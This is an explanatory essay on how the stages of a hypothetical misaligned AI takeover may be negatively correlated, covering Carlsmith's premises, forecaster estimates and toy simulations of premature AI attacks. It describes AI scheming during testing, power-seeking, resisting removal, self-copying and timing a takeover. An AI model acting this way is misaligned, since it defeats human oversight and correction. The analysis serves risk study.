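# Sources of negative correlation between the stages of a misaligned AI takeover

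## The stages of a takeover and what negative correlation between them means

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems permanently take control of the future from humanity without its consent. For a takeover to happen, five stages would all have to occur in turn: developers build very capable AI systems, those systems have aims that nobody intended, someone deploys them, they seek power, and people fail to stop them.

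The probability of a takeover depends on how likely each stage is and how the stages affect one another. An early stage might make a later one less likely, for instance by frightening people into taking precautions. This is a negative correlation, and it makes a takeover less probable than it would be if the stages were independent. An early stage can also make a later one more likely, which raises the estimate.

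### Misaligned AI, power-seeking and takeover

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, which is different from working badly. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the example of a program designed to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it misjudged a share price, it is incompetent but not misaligned, since it was trying to do what its designer wanted. Misaligned behaviour is the competent pursuit of an unintended aim, more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation.

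Misalignment also comes in degrees. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares several definitions, some based on a system's goals and others on its behaviour, and points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Such a system would hardly threaten anyone. The probability of this stage therefore depends a good deal on how strictly misalignment is defined. A loose definition makes misalignment nearly certain and moves most of the doubt to the later stages.

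Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence without permission, because these help with almost any aim. Some authors call it instrumental behaviour. Carlsmith distinguishes it from misalignment with the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should supply. This behaviour is misaligned and could do serious harm, but the harm is limited to the grid. If the AI hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted attempts to remove it, it would be seeking power.

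Whether misaligned systems would seek power is in dispute. The usual argument is that power is useful for nearly every goal, so a capable planner with nearly any goal will want it. Thorstad replies that money is also useful for nearly every goal, yet most people do not rob banks, because they care about other things too. To support the fear of a takeover, the argument's proponents would have to show that AI systems would pursue power even if doing so disempowered humanity. If misalignment guaranteed that, misalignment and power-seeking could be treated as one stage, but as things stand they need separate probabilities.

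The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) use "takeover" more broadly in *The Economics of p(doom)*, to mean any case where AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere, including cases where people handed the decisions over to cut costs or keep up with competitors. A takeover in this sense could turn out well if the AI had good aims. A takeover by misaligned AI is a narrower and worse event. On Carlsmith's account, many competing systems could bring it about, rather than a single dominant one, so long as practically all humans end up permanently without power.

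### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report contains the best-known attempt to estimate the probabilities of the stages. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and now works at Anthropic on the constitution for its AI model, Claude, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* page. The report concerns what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. "Advanced" means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. "Planning" means that they make and carry out plans using a model of the world. "Strategically aware" means that this model is accurate enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve.

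The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
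| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers practically all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his overall estimate had risen above 10%, though he did not give in it new figures for the separate premises.

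He asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, since an AI catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so.

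Carlsmith's reasons for these figures are more useful than the figures themselves. He doubted premise 2 because collections of specialised programs might do most of the work people want done, without anything that plans and understands its situation. On premise 3, he was unsure how hard the problem would be in practice, since a system only has to be safe in the situations it actually meets, and training it hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On premise 5, he observed that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. Premise 6, that losing control in this way would drastically reduce how good the future could be, is mostly a value judgement.

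Premise 5 depends largely on what Carlsmith calls correction, which is when people notice an AI's misaligned power-seeking and stop it. Some corrections would be easy, such as shutting down a system after a laboratory sees that it has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet. A system that had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to stop.

Other papers divide the stages differently. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, uses four steps: sufficiently capable systems, misaligned goals, power-seeking, and a permanent loss of human power. Growiec and Prettner put takeover before misalignment, so that AI first gains control of decisions and the quality of its aims then determines whether humanity does well or badly. They add another route to disaster, in which the aims start out good, circumstances change, and the AI resists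 having its aims revised. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, instead list ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. Failing that, the goals of powerful systems might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is lost only if all four protections fail, and its prospects depend partly on whether those failures are independent of one another.

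These choices affect which correlations one can see. Carlsmith's premise 3 covers both whether a system is misaligned and whether it looks good enough to deploy. If misaligned systems tend to look bad, the 40% for premise 3 already reflects that correlation, and multiplying the premises' probabilities won't reveal it.

### Conditional probability and negative correlation

The conditional probability of an event B given an event A, written P(B|A), is the probability that B happens given that A has happened. The probability that both happen is always P(A) × P(B|A).

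Suppose a commuter drives the same road on 100 winter mornings. The road is icy on 20 of them, and the commuter speeds on 30. If speeding were independent of ice, we would expect the commuter to speed on 30% of the icy mornings, which is 6. But the commuter slows down on seeing ice, and speeds on only 2 of the 20. Ice (A) and speeding (B) are negatively correlated because P(B|A), which is 10%, is smaller than P(B), which is 30%. This means the two events happen together less often than they would if they were independent.

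The dangerous combination occurs 2% of the time, which is 20% multiplied by 10%. Multiplying 20% by 30% gives 6%, which is wrong because it leaves out the driver's caution. Reducing the 2% further because people slow down on ice would count that caution twice, since the 10% already includes it.

Carlsmith's percentages are all of this second, conditional kind, so a negative correlation between the stages is a reason to set one of the later percentages lower, not to apply an extra discount to his final 5%. For example, one of his reasons for giving premise 4 a 35% chance of being false is that he expects a good number of warning shots (visible, correctable failures that are evidence of a danger that could later be catastrophic) before any trillion-dollar failure. The premise can then be true only if people have not responded to them adequately. Accepting his 65% and then subtracting something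 for warning shots would count them twice, so a reader who thinks he gave them too little weight should replace the 65% itself.

Thorstad restates the six premises as unconditional claims. This suits a paper about whether the premises are true, but Carlsmith's percentages do not apply to the restated premises.

In the icy road example, drivers can also speed when the road is dry, but an AI system can't disempower anyone until someone builds it. On a literal comparison, a later stage of this kind is always more likely once the earlier stage has happened, because it was impossible before. The sensible comparison assumes the dangerous system exists and varies what people have learned. This means estimating how likely people would be to fail against a power-seeking AI if the earlier stages had taught them nothing and given them no new tools, and then how much the actual lessons and tools lower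 that probability.

People also have to notice an earlier stage before it can make them more careful. A misaligned AI can prevent this by scheming, which means deliberately behaving well until it has a better chance of getting what it wants. Carlsmith argues that deployment brings influence, so a system that wants influence has reason to behave well during testing. If the scheming succeeds, the earlier stage happens without making anyone more careful.

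### Common causes

Many people expect the stages to be positively correlated, because a single cause may make several of them more likely. Very fast progress would bring capable systems sooner and leave less time to align them or to respond when they fail. Competition would tempt developers to neglect safety and deploy early. Weak institutions would let unsafe systems through and then respond slowly to the consequences. Growiec and Prettner describe much of this as the present situation, in which developers are racing one another, little time is left, and regulation arrives late and mostly addresses other problems.

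Carlsmith's own numbers already include a positive correlation. In an appendix, he shortens the argument to three premises, leaving out the one about incentives, and lowers the difficulty of alignment from 40% to 35%. He explains that without strong incentives to build APS systems, a misaligned one is less likely to look worth deploying. Together, the two figures imply a probability of only about 15% when incentives are weak. Carlsmith also warns that people who assign probabilities to a long chain of premises may struggle to imagine that the earlier ones have come true, and so may underestimate how correlated the stages are. For example, a reader who finds 40% natural for premise 5 may not have really pictured a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and the usual safeguards did not prevent it.

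None of this rules out negative correlation. The commuter who leaves at five in the morning encounters more ice and an emptier road, where it is tempting to drive faster, but may still slow down on seeing the ice.

### Five possible sources of negative correlation

Five mechanisms might make a later stage less likely once an earlier one has come true. They work between different pairs of stages:

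- If misalignment is common, some early or overconfident system may attempt more than it can manage and fail in public, so that people guard better against its successors. This connects misalignment with the failure of correction.
- Since power helps with so many aims, a system inclined to seek it may do so in small and noticeable ways, such as taking access nobody gave it, long before it could win a contest with humanity. Here the connection is between power-seeking and the failure of correction.
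- A system that disregards what its users want is a poor product, and its developers have commercial as well as ethical reasons to hold it back, which connects misalignment with deployment.
- More capable models may understand human values better, and that may make it easier to give them acceptable aims. If so, the arrival of very capable systems makes misalignment less likely.
- The progress that produces an AI capable of attempting a takeover may also give defenders AI of similar ability, for finding security flaws or watching other systems. This connects the building of capable systems with the failure of correction.

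## How much negative correlation changes the estimate

A negative correlation between two stages can remove all of the risk or hardly any of it, depending on how likely each stage is separately. In a simplified model, a takeover requires two events. M is the event that someone deploys misaligned systems capable of attempting a takeover, and W is the event that people's defences are too weak to stop such systems. W can be true even if M is false, just as a town can have a weak flood wall in a dry year.

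### The covariance formula and its limits

The probability that both events happen is

P(M and W) = P(M) × P(W) + Cov(M, W)

If M and W are independent, the probability that both occur is P(M) × P(W). Otherwise, it differs from that product by the covariance, Cov(M, W), which is negative if deploying misaligned systems leads people to strengthen their defences.

The covariance can only be so negative, because two very likely events must often occur together. Suppose M is true in 90 out of 100 equally likely futures, and so is W. Only 10 futures lack M and only 10 lack W, so at least 80 must have both. In general, the joint probability is at least max(0, P(M) + P(W) − 1) and at most the smaller of P(M) and P(W).

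| Probability of M and of W, each | Both, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 0% | 40% |
| 70% | 49% | 40% | 70% |
| 90% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

Correlation matters a lot to someone who gives each event a 40% chance. The risk is 16% if the events are independent, but zero if defences are too weak only in futures where nobody deploys a misaligned system. With a less extreme correlation, where defences are too weak in 20% of the futures with misaligned deployment rather than 40%, the risk is 8%. For a pessimist who gives each event 90%, negative correlation can lower the risk by only one percentage point, from 81% to 80%. The pessimist has more reason to think about positive correlation, which could raise the risk by nine points.

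These limits take the overall probability of W as given, but a good argument for one of the five mechanisms will often change it. The pessimist might first think that defences have a 90% chance of being too weak whether or not anyone deploys misaligned systems, and then become convinced that such systems would misbehave visibly, which would cut the chance to 60% in the futures that contain them. The risk would fall from 81% to 54%. But the overall probability of W would also fall, to 63%, and independence would now give a risk of about 57%. The covariance would be only about three points, although the mechanism had lowered the risk by 27. So negative correlation barely helps a pessimist whose 90% for weak defences already accounts for everything people might learn, but that isn't a reason for pessimists to ignore warnings.

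Correlation can change the estimate more when there are more stages. With five stages at 90% each, assuming independence gives 59%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. With five stages at 80% each, assuming independence gives 33%, but the true figure could be as low as zero.

### How a common cause can reverse the sign

Misalignment can make people more careful in every kind of world and still be correlated with weak defences overall. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. The invented figures below describe 100 futures with fast progress and 100 with slow progress.

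| Progress | Futures with misaligned deployment | Defences too weak in | Futures without it | Defences too weak in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Slow | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 27 (30%) |
| All futures | 90 | 41 (46%) | 110 | 43 (39%) |

In the fast futures, misaligned deployment lowers the chance of weak defences from 80% to 50%, and in the slow ones from 30% to 10%. But across all 200 futures, defences are too weak in about 46% of those with misaligned deployment and 39% of those without. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because most of the misaligned deployments happen when progress is fast, and defences tend to be weak then anyway.

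The covariance has two parts. Within the fast and slow worlds, it averages −3.3 percentage points because people respond to misalignment. The difference between the worlds adds 4.9 points because fast progress raises both probabilities. The total is +1.6 points, so the risk is 20.5%, compared with 18.9% under independence.

The response reduces the risk even though the overall correlation is positive. If misaligned deployment had taught people nothing, defences would have been too weak in 80% of the fast futures and 30% of the slow ones, and the risk would have been 33.5%. The response lowers that by 13 percentage points. This reduction is what matters to someone deciding whether to spend money on detecting misbehaviour, while the overall correlation matters to someone multiplying an overall probability of misalignment by an overall probability of weak defences.

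Experts appear to treat the speed of progress as a common cause of danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability of this happening by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Forecasters on both sides wrote that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Some also expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster could become that large. The survey asked about deaths rather than a takeover, but the reasoning has the same form as the example, since people respond to danger in both worlds but have less time to do so when progress is rapid.

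### The multiple stage fallacy

One way to avoid the reversed sign is to estimate the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones have happened, as Carlsmith did. These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate well, but multiplying them is correct whether or not the events are independent, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes in its own accounting of existential risk.

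Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks people are so bad at estimating an outcome's probability stage by stage that they should avoid the method. He coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a small number. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which made the nomination at most 2% likely.

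By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. According to Arbital's article *Multiple stage fallacy*, a low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable. The mistake was more likely in Silver's figures for the last two stages. The candidate's strength was a common cause of success at every stage, so a candidate who had won the first four was probably much stronger than Silver had believed and had better than even odds in each of the last two.

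The article describes several errors that tend to occur together. People may use probabilities that ignore the earlier stages, or they may try to account for those stages but adjust too little, as Carlsmith warned. They also treat optional stages as necessary. For example, Silver's last stage was a contest at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to make it irrelevant. And since people dislike giving probabilities near 0% or 100%, anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by adding stages.

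Pessimists about AI can make the same mistake as optimists, because splitting survival into many parts makes it look unlikely, just as splitting disaster does. In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and a doubter, the pessimist argues that two dozen things will change between the time when people can still correct an AI and the time when they can't, and that nobody could get all of them right at the first attempt. If each has a 95% chance of going well and they are independent, the chance that all do is only 29%. For a 90% chance of overall success, each would need a chance of about 99.6%, which few people would dare to write down. The doubter replies that the same reasoning could have "proved" that image generators would never work, since they had to learn to draw hands and birds and choose pleasing colours. Those problems turned out not to be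 independent.

A comment on the dialogue argues that if a development team repeatedly notices and fixes early failures, an observer should become less confident that the team will prevent the next one. Each repair removes a particular fault, but a long series of repairs is also evidence that the team doesn't anticipate trouble. That is fine as long as there is time to repair each problem, but an attempted takeover might not leave enough.

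The blogger jefftk defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had singled out his staged estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, and jefftk replied that he had assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had gone well. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating him would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He accepted that imagining a series of successes is not the same as seeing them happen. But he said that businesses regularly predict their sales by estimating how many people pass each step towards a purchase, and that in his experience this works much better than guessing the final rate. He also asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing, which is fair, since one surprising election doesn't establish a general bias.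 However, estimates of a takeover can't be checked against past cases, as a business can check each step against thousands of earlier customers.

### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

A recent dispute about this concerned a review by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought the book greatly overstated the chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. To estimate the risk himself, he listed five things that could prevent that outcome and gave each a probability that assumes the others have failed.

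| Possible protection | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable aims | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed where ordinary training did not | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut the systems down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Superintelligent AI proves unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

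The fourth row reflects the negative correlation between misalignment and the failure of correction. Without that row, the estimate would be about 6.5%, so the expected response to near misses removes more than half of the remaining risk.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused the blogger Bentham's Bulldog of committing the multiple stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog knew of the objection. He replied that he was explicitly assuming at each stage that the other protections had failed, and even then he didn't think disaster was close to guaranteed. He also considered Silver's case different, because a candidate who has passed the first three stages will very probably pass the rest.

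Bentham's Bulldog is right that if his five conditional probabilities are correct, so is the 2.6%, however the events are correlated. Harms disputes whether he really conditioned on the earlier failures, and some of the criticisms are convincing. Bentham's Bulldog expects better alignment methods to work partly because developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the behaviour they want. But the third row applies only if training of that kind has already failed. He also supports the 20% in the last row partly by suggesting that an AI might need experiments it couldn't run discreetly. By that point people have either missed the danger or failed to stop it, so, as Harms objects, it is unclear why the AI would need to hide.

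Harms suggests merging the second and third rows, which would give a 91% chance that alignment succeeds one way or another. The arithmetic doesn't change, but 91% looks much bolder than two separate estimates of 70%. The two rows are also likely to share causes of failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates how much this can matter by comparing one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, they do so 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as the single technique. Ordinary training and better alignment methods fall somewhere between these two cases. If the failure of ordinary training is a sign that alignment is hard, and the chance that better methods also fail is therefore 60% instead of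 30%, the blogger's total doubles to 5.2%.

Harms is less persuasive on the near-miss row. He counts five things that have to go right. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, he points out, the chance of all five is about one in three, and using that instead of 60% would raise the total risk to 4.4%. But he objects to this kind of reasoning himself, and the five are surely correlated, since a more frightening incident is easier to notice and gives governments more reason to cooperate. He was partly making fun of Bentham's Bulldog, who had used the same calculation to argue that doom was unlikely. Harms has a point that the 60% covers many events, but the calculation doesn't establish a better figure.

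The table also leaves out some routes to disaster. Harms mentions deliberate misuse, a single rogue system in a world of mostly aligned ones, and a gradual loss of influence as machines outcompete people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides existential outcomes into those that follow a specified catastrophe and those that happen without it. The total probability is the sum of both, so leaving out the second assumes that its probability is zero. Misuse is no objection to Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%, because he separately estimated the other ways AI might be used to destroy or disempower humanity, at about 8%. A gradual takeover by misaligned AI remains an objection, because it might never produce a near miss dramatic enough to make anyone shut the AI down.

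Harms would replace the five stages with two: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether things go well if they do. The blogger's figures imply a 2.9% chance of disaster once superintelligence exists, and Harms thinks anyone who puts that chance below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. Estimating it directly is a useful check on the table, because someone who accepts every row but finds 2.9% absurdly low should change a row. But using only the two stages would lose information. One person might give 2.9% because they think alignment is easy and another because they expect people to react to near misses, and they would need very different evidence to change their minds.

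### Reviewers' and superforecasters' estimates

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's 2021 report, which arrived at about 5%, and most of them gave their own figures for the six premises. Ten of the reviewers appear below. Of the other two, the researcher Nate Soares combined several premises and arrived at more than 77%, and an anonymous reviewer gave less than 0.001%.

| Reviewer | Systems possible | Incentives | Alignment hard | Serious failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
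|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
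| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |

The reviewers' overall estimates don't always equal the product of their probabilities for the six premises. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He was one of the reviewers who worried about the multiple stage fallacy. Lifland's overall estimate of 30% does match the product of his probabilities, but he put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40% because he thought the premises missed some scenarios.

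The anonymous reviewer in the last row gave an unusual pair of estimates. This person gave serious failures only a 10% chance, expecting warning shots and feedback to prevent them, but gave disempowerment a 90% chance if such failures did occur. The combination makes sense because, if warnings usually work, a trillion dollars of damage is strong evidence that they haven't worked this time.

A later analysis measured how the reviewers' answers varied together. Of the 15 pairs formed by the six premises, 13 were positively correlated, meaning that reviewers who gave a higher figure for one premise tended to give a higher figure for the other. If each sign were an independent coin toss, two or fewer negative correlations would occur only about 0.4% of the time. But the 15 correlations are not independent of one another, so the coin-toss test doesn't apply, and the analysis's author warned readers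 to put almost no trust in the result. The author had also left out one reviewer and divided Soares's combined estimates evenly among the premises, and wondered whether the calculation would have appeared if it had come out the other way.

Even a flawless version would measure the wrong thing, because it would show how people's estimates correlate with each other rather than how the events do. For example, suppose an optimist gives misaligned deployment a 20% chance, and thinks defences would be too weak 20% of the time if it happened and 40% if it didn't. A pessimist's figures are 80%, 60% and 80%. Both believe that misaligned deployment makes weak defences less likely, yet their answers are positively correlated because the pessimist's numbers are all higher. The reviewers' table could therefore look as it does even if every reviewer expected strong negative correlation between the stages.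 To find out, one would have to ask each reviewer how likely a later stage would be if an earlier one turned out differently.

Disagreement between forecasters does matter to a reader who can't tell which one is right. A reader who gives the optimist and the pessimist equal weight should think weak defences 52% likely if misaligned deployment happens and 48% likely if it doesn't, even though each forecaster thinks misaligned deployment makes weak defences less likely. This is because misaligned deployment would be evidence that the pessimist was right, just as it was evidence about which world we were in in the fast and slow example. Averaging the forecasters' answers to each question and then multiplying therefore understates the risk here. It gives 50% × 40%, or 20%, whereas the average of the two forecasters' risks (4% and 48%) is 26%.

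Something similar may explain a gap in the largest set of estimates for Carlsmith's premises. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting shorter-term events, how likely each premise was. In May 2023 their median answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to about 0.2%, but the median answer to a direct question about the overall risk was 1%. The forecasters could have committed the multiple stage fallacy by not properly imagining that the earlier premises were true. The gap could also come from multiplying medians, since the median forecaster on one premise may not be the median forecaster on the next. We can't tell which explanation is right from the medians alone.

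The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the rest. They gave 25% for serious failures and 5% for disempowerment, compared with his 65% and 40%. They thought something would usually stop the harm from growing, though they were not especially optimistic about building or aligning the systems. The exact size of such small probabilities deserves little weight. In one 2023 survey, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and about 750,000 times smaller when it asked for odds of one in some number.

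### Newer estimates

More recent surveys seldom divide the risk into Carlsmith's premises, but they do provide newer estimates of timelines and overall risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, most experts expected artificial general intelligence before 2100, with a median date of 2050. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety, the median date was 2033, and the median risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. Respondents who expected the technology sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation between date and risk was weak (−0.25). This is again a pattern across people. The Forecasting Research Institute's questions about how the risk would change if progress were slow or rapid are closer to what is needed.

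The median expert on the same institute's panel also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion of damage, far above the 1% to 5% they gave to a global catastrophe by the same date. The gap might mean that experts expect people to learn from the smaller disaster. But it would also exist if the two risks were largely unrelated, and forecasters most often expected the smaller events to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Asking the panel for the risk of catastrophe with and without an earlier, smaller disaster would help separate these explanations.

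One person's forecast shows how the same events can move two stages in opposite directions. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* updates a 2025 estimate built from eleven claims, each of which, if true, would be a reason not to expect AI to destroy humanity. After a year of publicised but non-catastrophic AI incidents, the author was more hopeful that people would identify a misaligned AI and stop it, and gave this a 30% chance. But the author also took some of the year's misbehaviour, such as AI systems breaking into databases while admitting it was wrong, as weak evidence against the idea that greater intelligence brings better morals. The estimate based on the eleven claims rose from 37.5% to 42.2%.

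The headline figure rose much more, from 3.38% to 17.42%, mainly because the author now thought most of the earlier reductions for outside considerations, such as the failure of past predictions of doom, had been mistaken. Those reductions had cut the staged estimate more than tenfold. The author still gives 60% of the weight to superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, but admits that this weight is largely arbitrary. Raising it to 80% would lower the figure to about 9%, a bigger change than a year of evidence about the eleven claims had produced.

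## Failed attempts by early and overconfident systems

If many AI systems were misaligned, at least one would probably try to seize power too soon and fail in public, revealing the danger early. There might be no such warning if only two or three systems were misaligned.

Suppose there are n misaligned systems, and each has a probability w of making a failed attempt that people notice. If the systems are independent, all of them avoid this with probability (1 − w)^n, so the probability of at least one visible failure is

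1 − (1 − w)^n

When w is 2%, this is about 10% for five systems and 64% for fifty.

But having more misaligned systems also means more chances for one to succeed. Suppose they appear one after another, each with a 2% chance of failing visibly and a 0.2% chance of taking over, and people stop all the later ones after the first visible failure. The risk of takeover is then about 1% with five systems and 6% with fifty. If people learned nothing from failures, it would be about 1% with five and 9.5% with fifty. So the failures remove about a third of the risk from fifty systems, but fifty are still more dangerous than five. The failures would remove more of the risk, 64%, if people had all fifty chances to see one before any system was strong enough to take over.

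### titotal's simulations

*The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), by the blogger titotal, argues that we should expect failed attempts first, because the most overconfident AI would attack before the better-prepared ones. Its attack would alert people to the others. The title refers to a video-game player who became famous for charging at the monsters while the rest of his team was still planning.

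In the basic model, a thousand misaligned AIs are secretly planning a takeover. Each needs ten years of preparation to have a good chance of winning (say 80%), but has to guess how long it needs. The guesses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds fall between 8 and 12. Each AI attacks once the time it guessed has passed.

Most of the AIs guess roughly right, but the date of the first attack depends only on the lowest guess, which is usually far too low. The first attack typically comes after about 3.8 years. titotal then varied the number of AIs and how they appear.

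| AIs in the simulation | First attack |
|---|---|
| 1,000 at once | Most often after 3.8 years, and never close to 10 |
| 10 at once | Most often after 7.5 years, and almost never fully prepared |
| 3 at once | Sometimes fully prepared |
| Successive releases over 5 years | Median of 1.7 years, and 7.6 years premature |
| Successive releases over 50 years, with the preparation needed falling from 100 years to 1 | Fully prepared |
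| The same, but falling from 70 years to 1 | Premature |

The first attack is fully prepared only if every AI guesses ten years or more. This happens in about one in a thousand runs with ten AIs and one in eight with three.

In the five-year simulation, the preparation time an AI needs falls from ten years to one as models improve, and the standard deviation of the AIs' guesses about that time falls from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the first attacker was usually an early system that was weak and bad at forecasting. The fifty-year simulation had a different result because its earliest systems need about a century to prepare. Even an overconfident one expects to prepare for decades, and in that time a much better system arrives and needs only a year. titotal concludes that the AIs win if their capabilities improve quickly and the early errors are not too large.

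These are toy models, as titotal says, and their dates are not reliable. They do show that when many systems make separate guesses, the accuracy of the typical one hardly matters. However, they assume that every AI will eventually attack and that each makes its own guess.

titotal also expects warnings from people who misuse AI and from well-meaning AI that makes terrible mistakes, such as a military drone that bombs a paintball club because it takes the players for soldiers. Such accidents might well frighten people into better precautions. But they could happen just as easily if no system were misaligned, so they lower the risk without making misalignment and weak defences negatively correlated.

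### Do AI systems overestimate themselves?

The guesses in titotal's basic model are right on average. Real AI systems seem to be too optimistic, which would make the first attack happen earlier. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model predicted that it would solve more tasks than it did.

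The models also received a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a solved task and costing $1 for a failed one. They could solve about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would have earned nothing on average. Their choices were sensible given their stated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, which reduced their profits. Some models learned from their losses. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, while GPT-4.1 barely changed. A misaligned AI that overestimated its chances in the same way could plan rationally and still attack too soon.

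titotal also assumes that weaker systems are worse forecasters. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, found this pattern in three models that had to complete computer tasks by typing commands. The strongest, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the two small models by 22 and 38. On one task the weakest model gave itself an 88% chance and then failed all 32 attempts. Three models are not many, though, and Barkan and colleagues found no general tendency for newer or larger models to judge themselves better, although the Claude models did improve.

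Even strong models can badly misjudge their chances of success near the limit of their abilities. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). On the 87 problems that turned out to be suitable, it gave itself an average 62% chance but solved nine (10%).

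Letting the model choose its problems probably widened the gap. Anyone who picks problems because they look easy will tend to pick ones they have underestimated, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. A misaligned AI deciding when to attack could make the same mistake, because it would act when its estimate of its chances was unusually high. Still, the model loses nothing when a proof fails, and judging whether one can prove a theorem is very different from judging whether one can defeat humanity. The model's confidence was also somewhat informative, since it solved 24% of the problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance and 7% of the rest. A system that knew its own record could lower all its estimates and act only on the highest ones.

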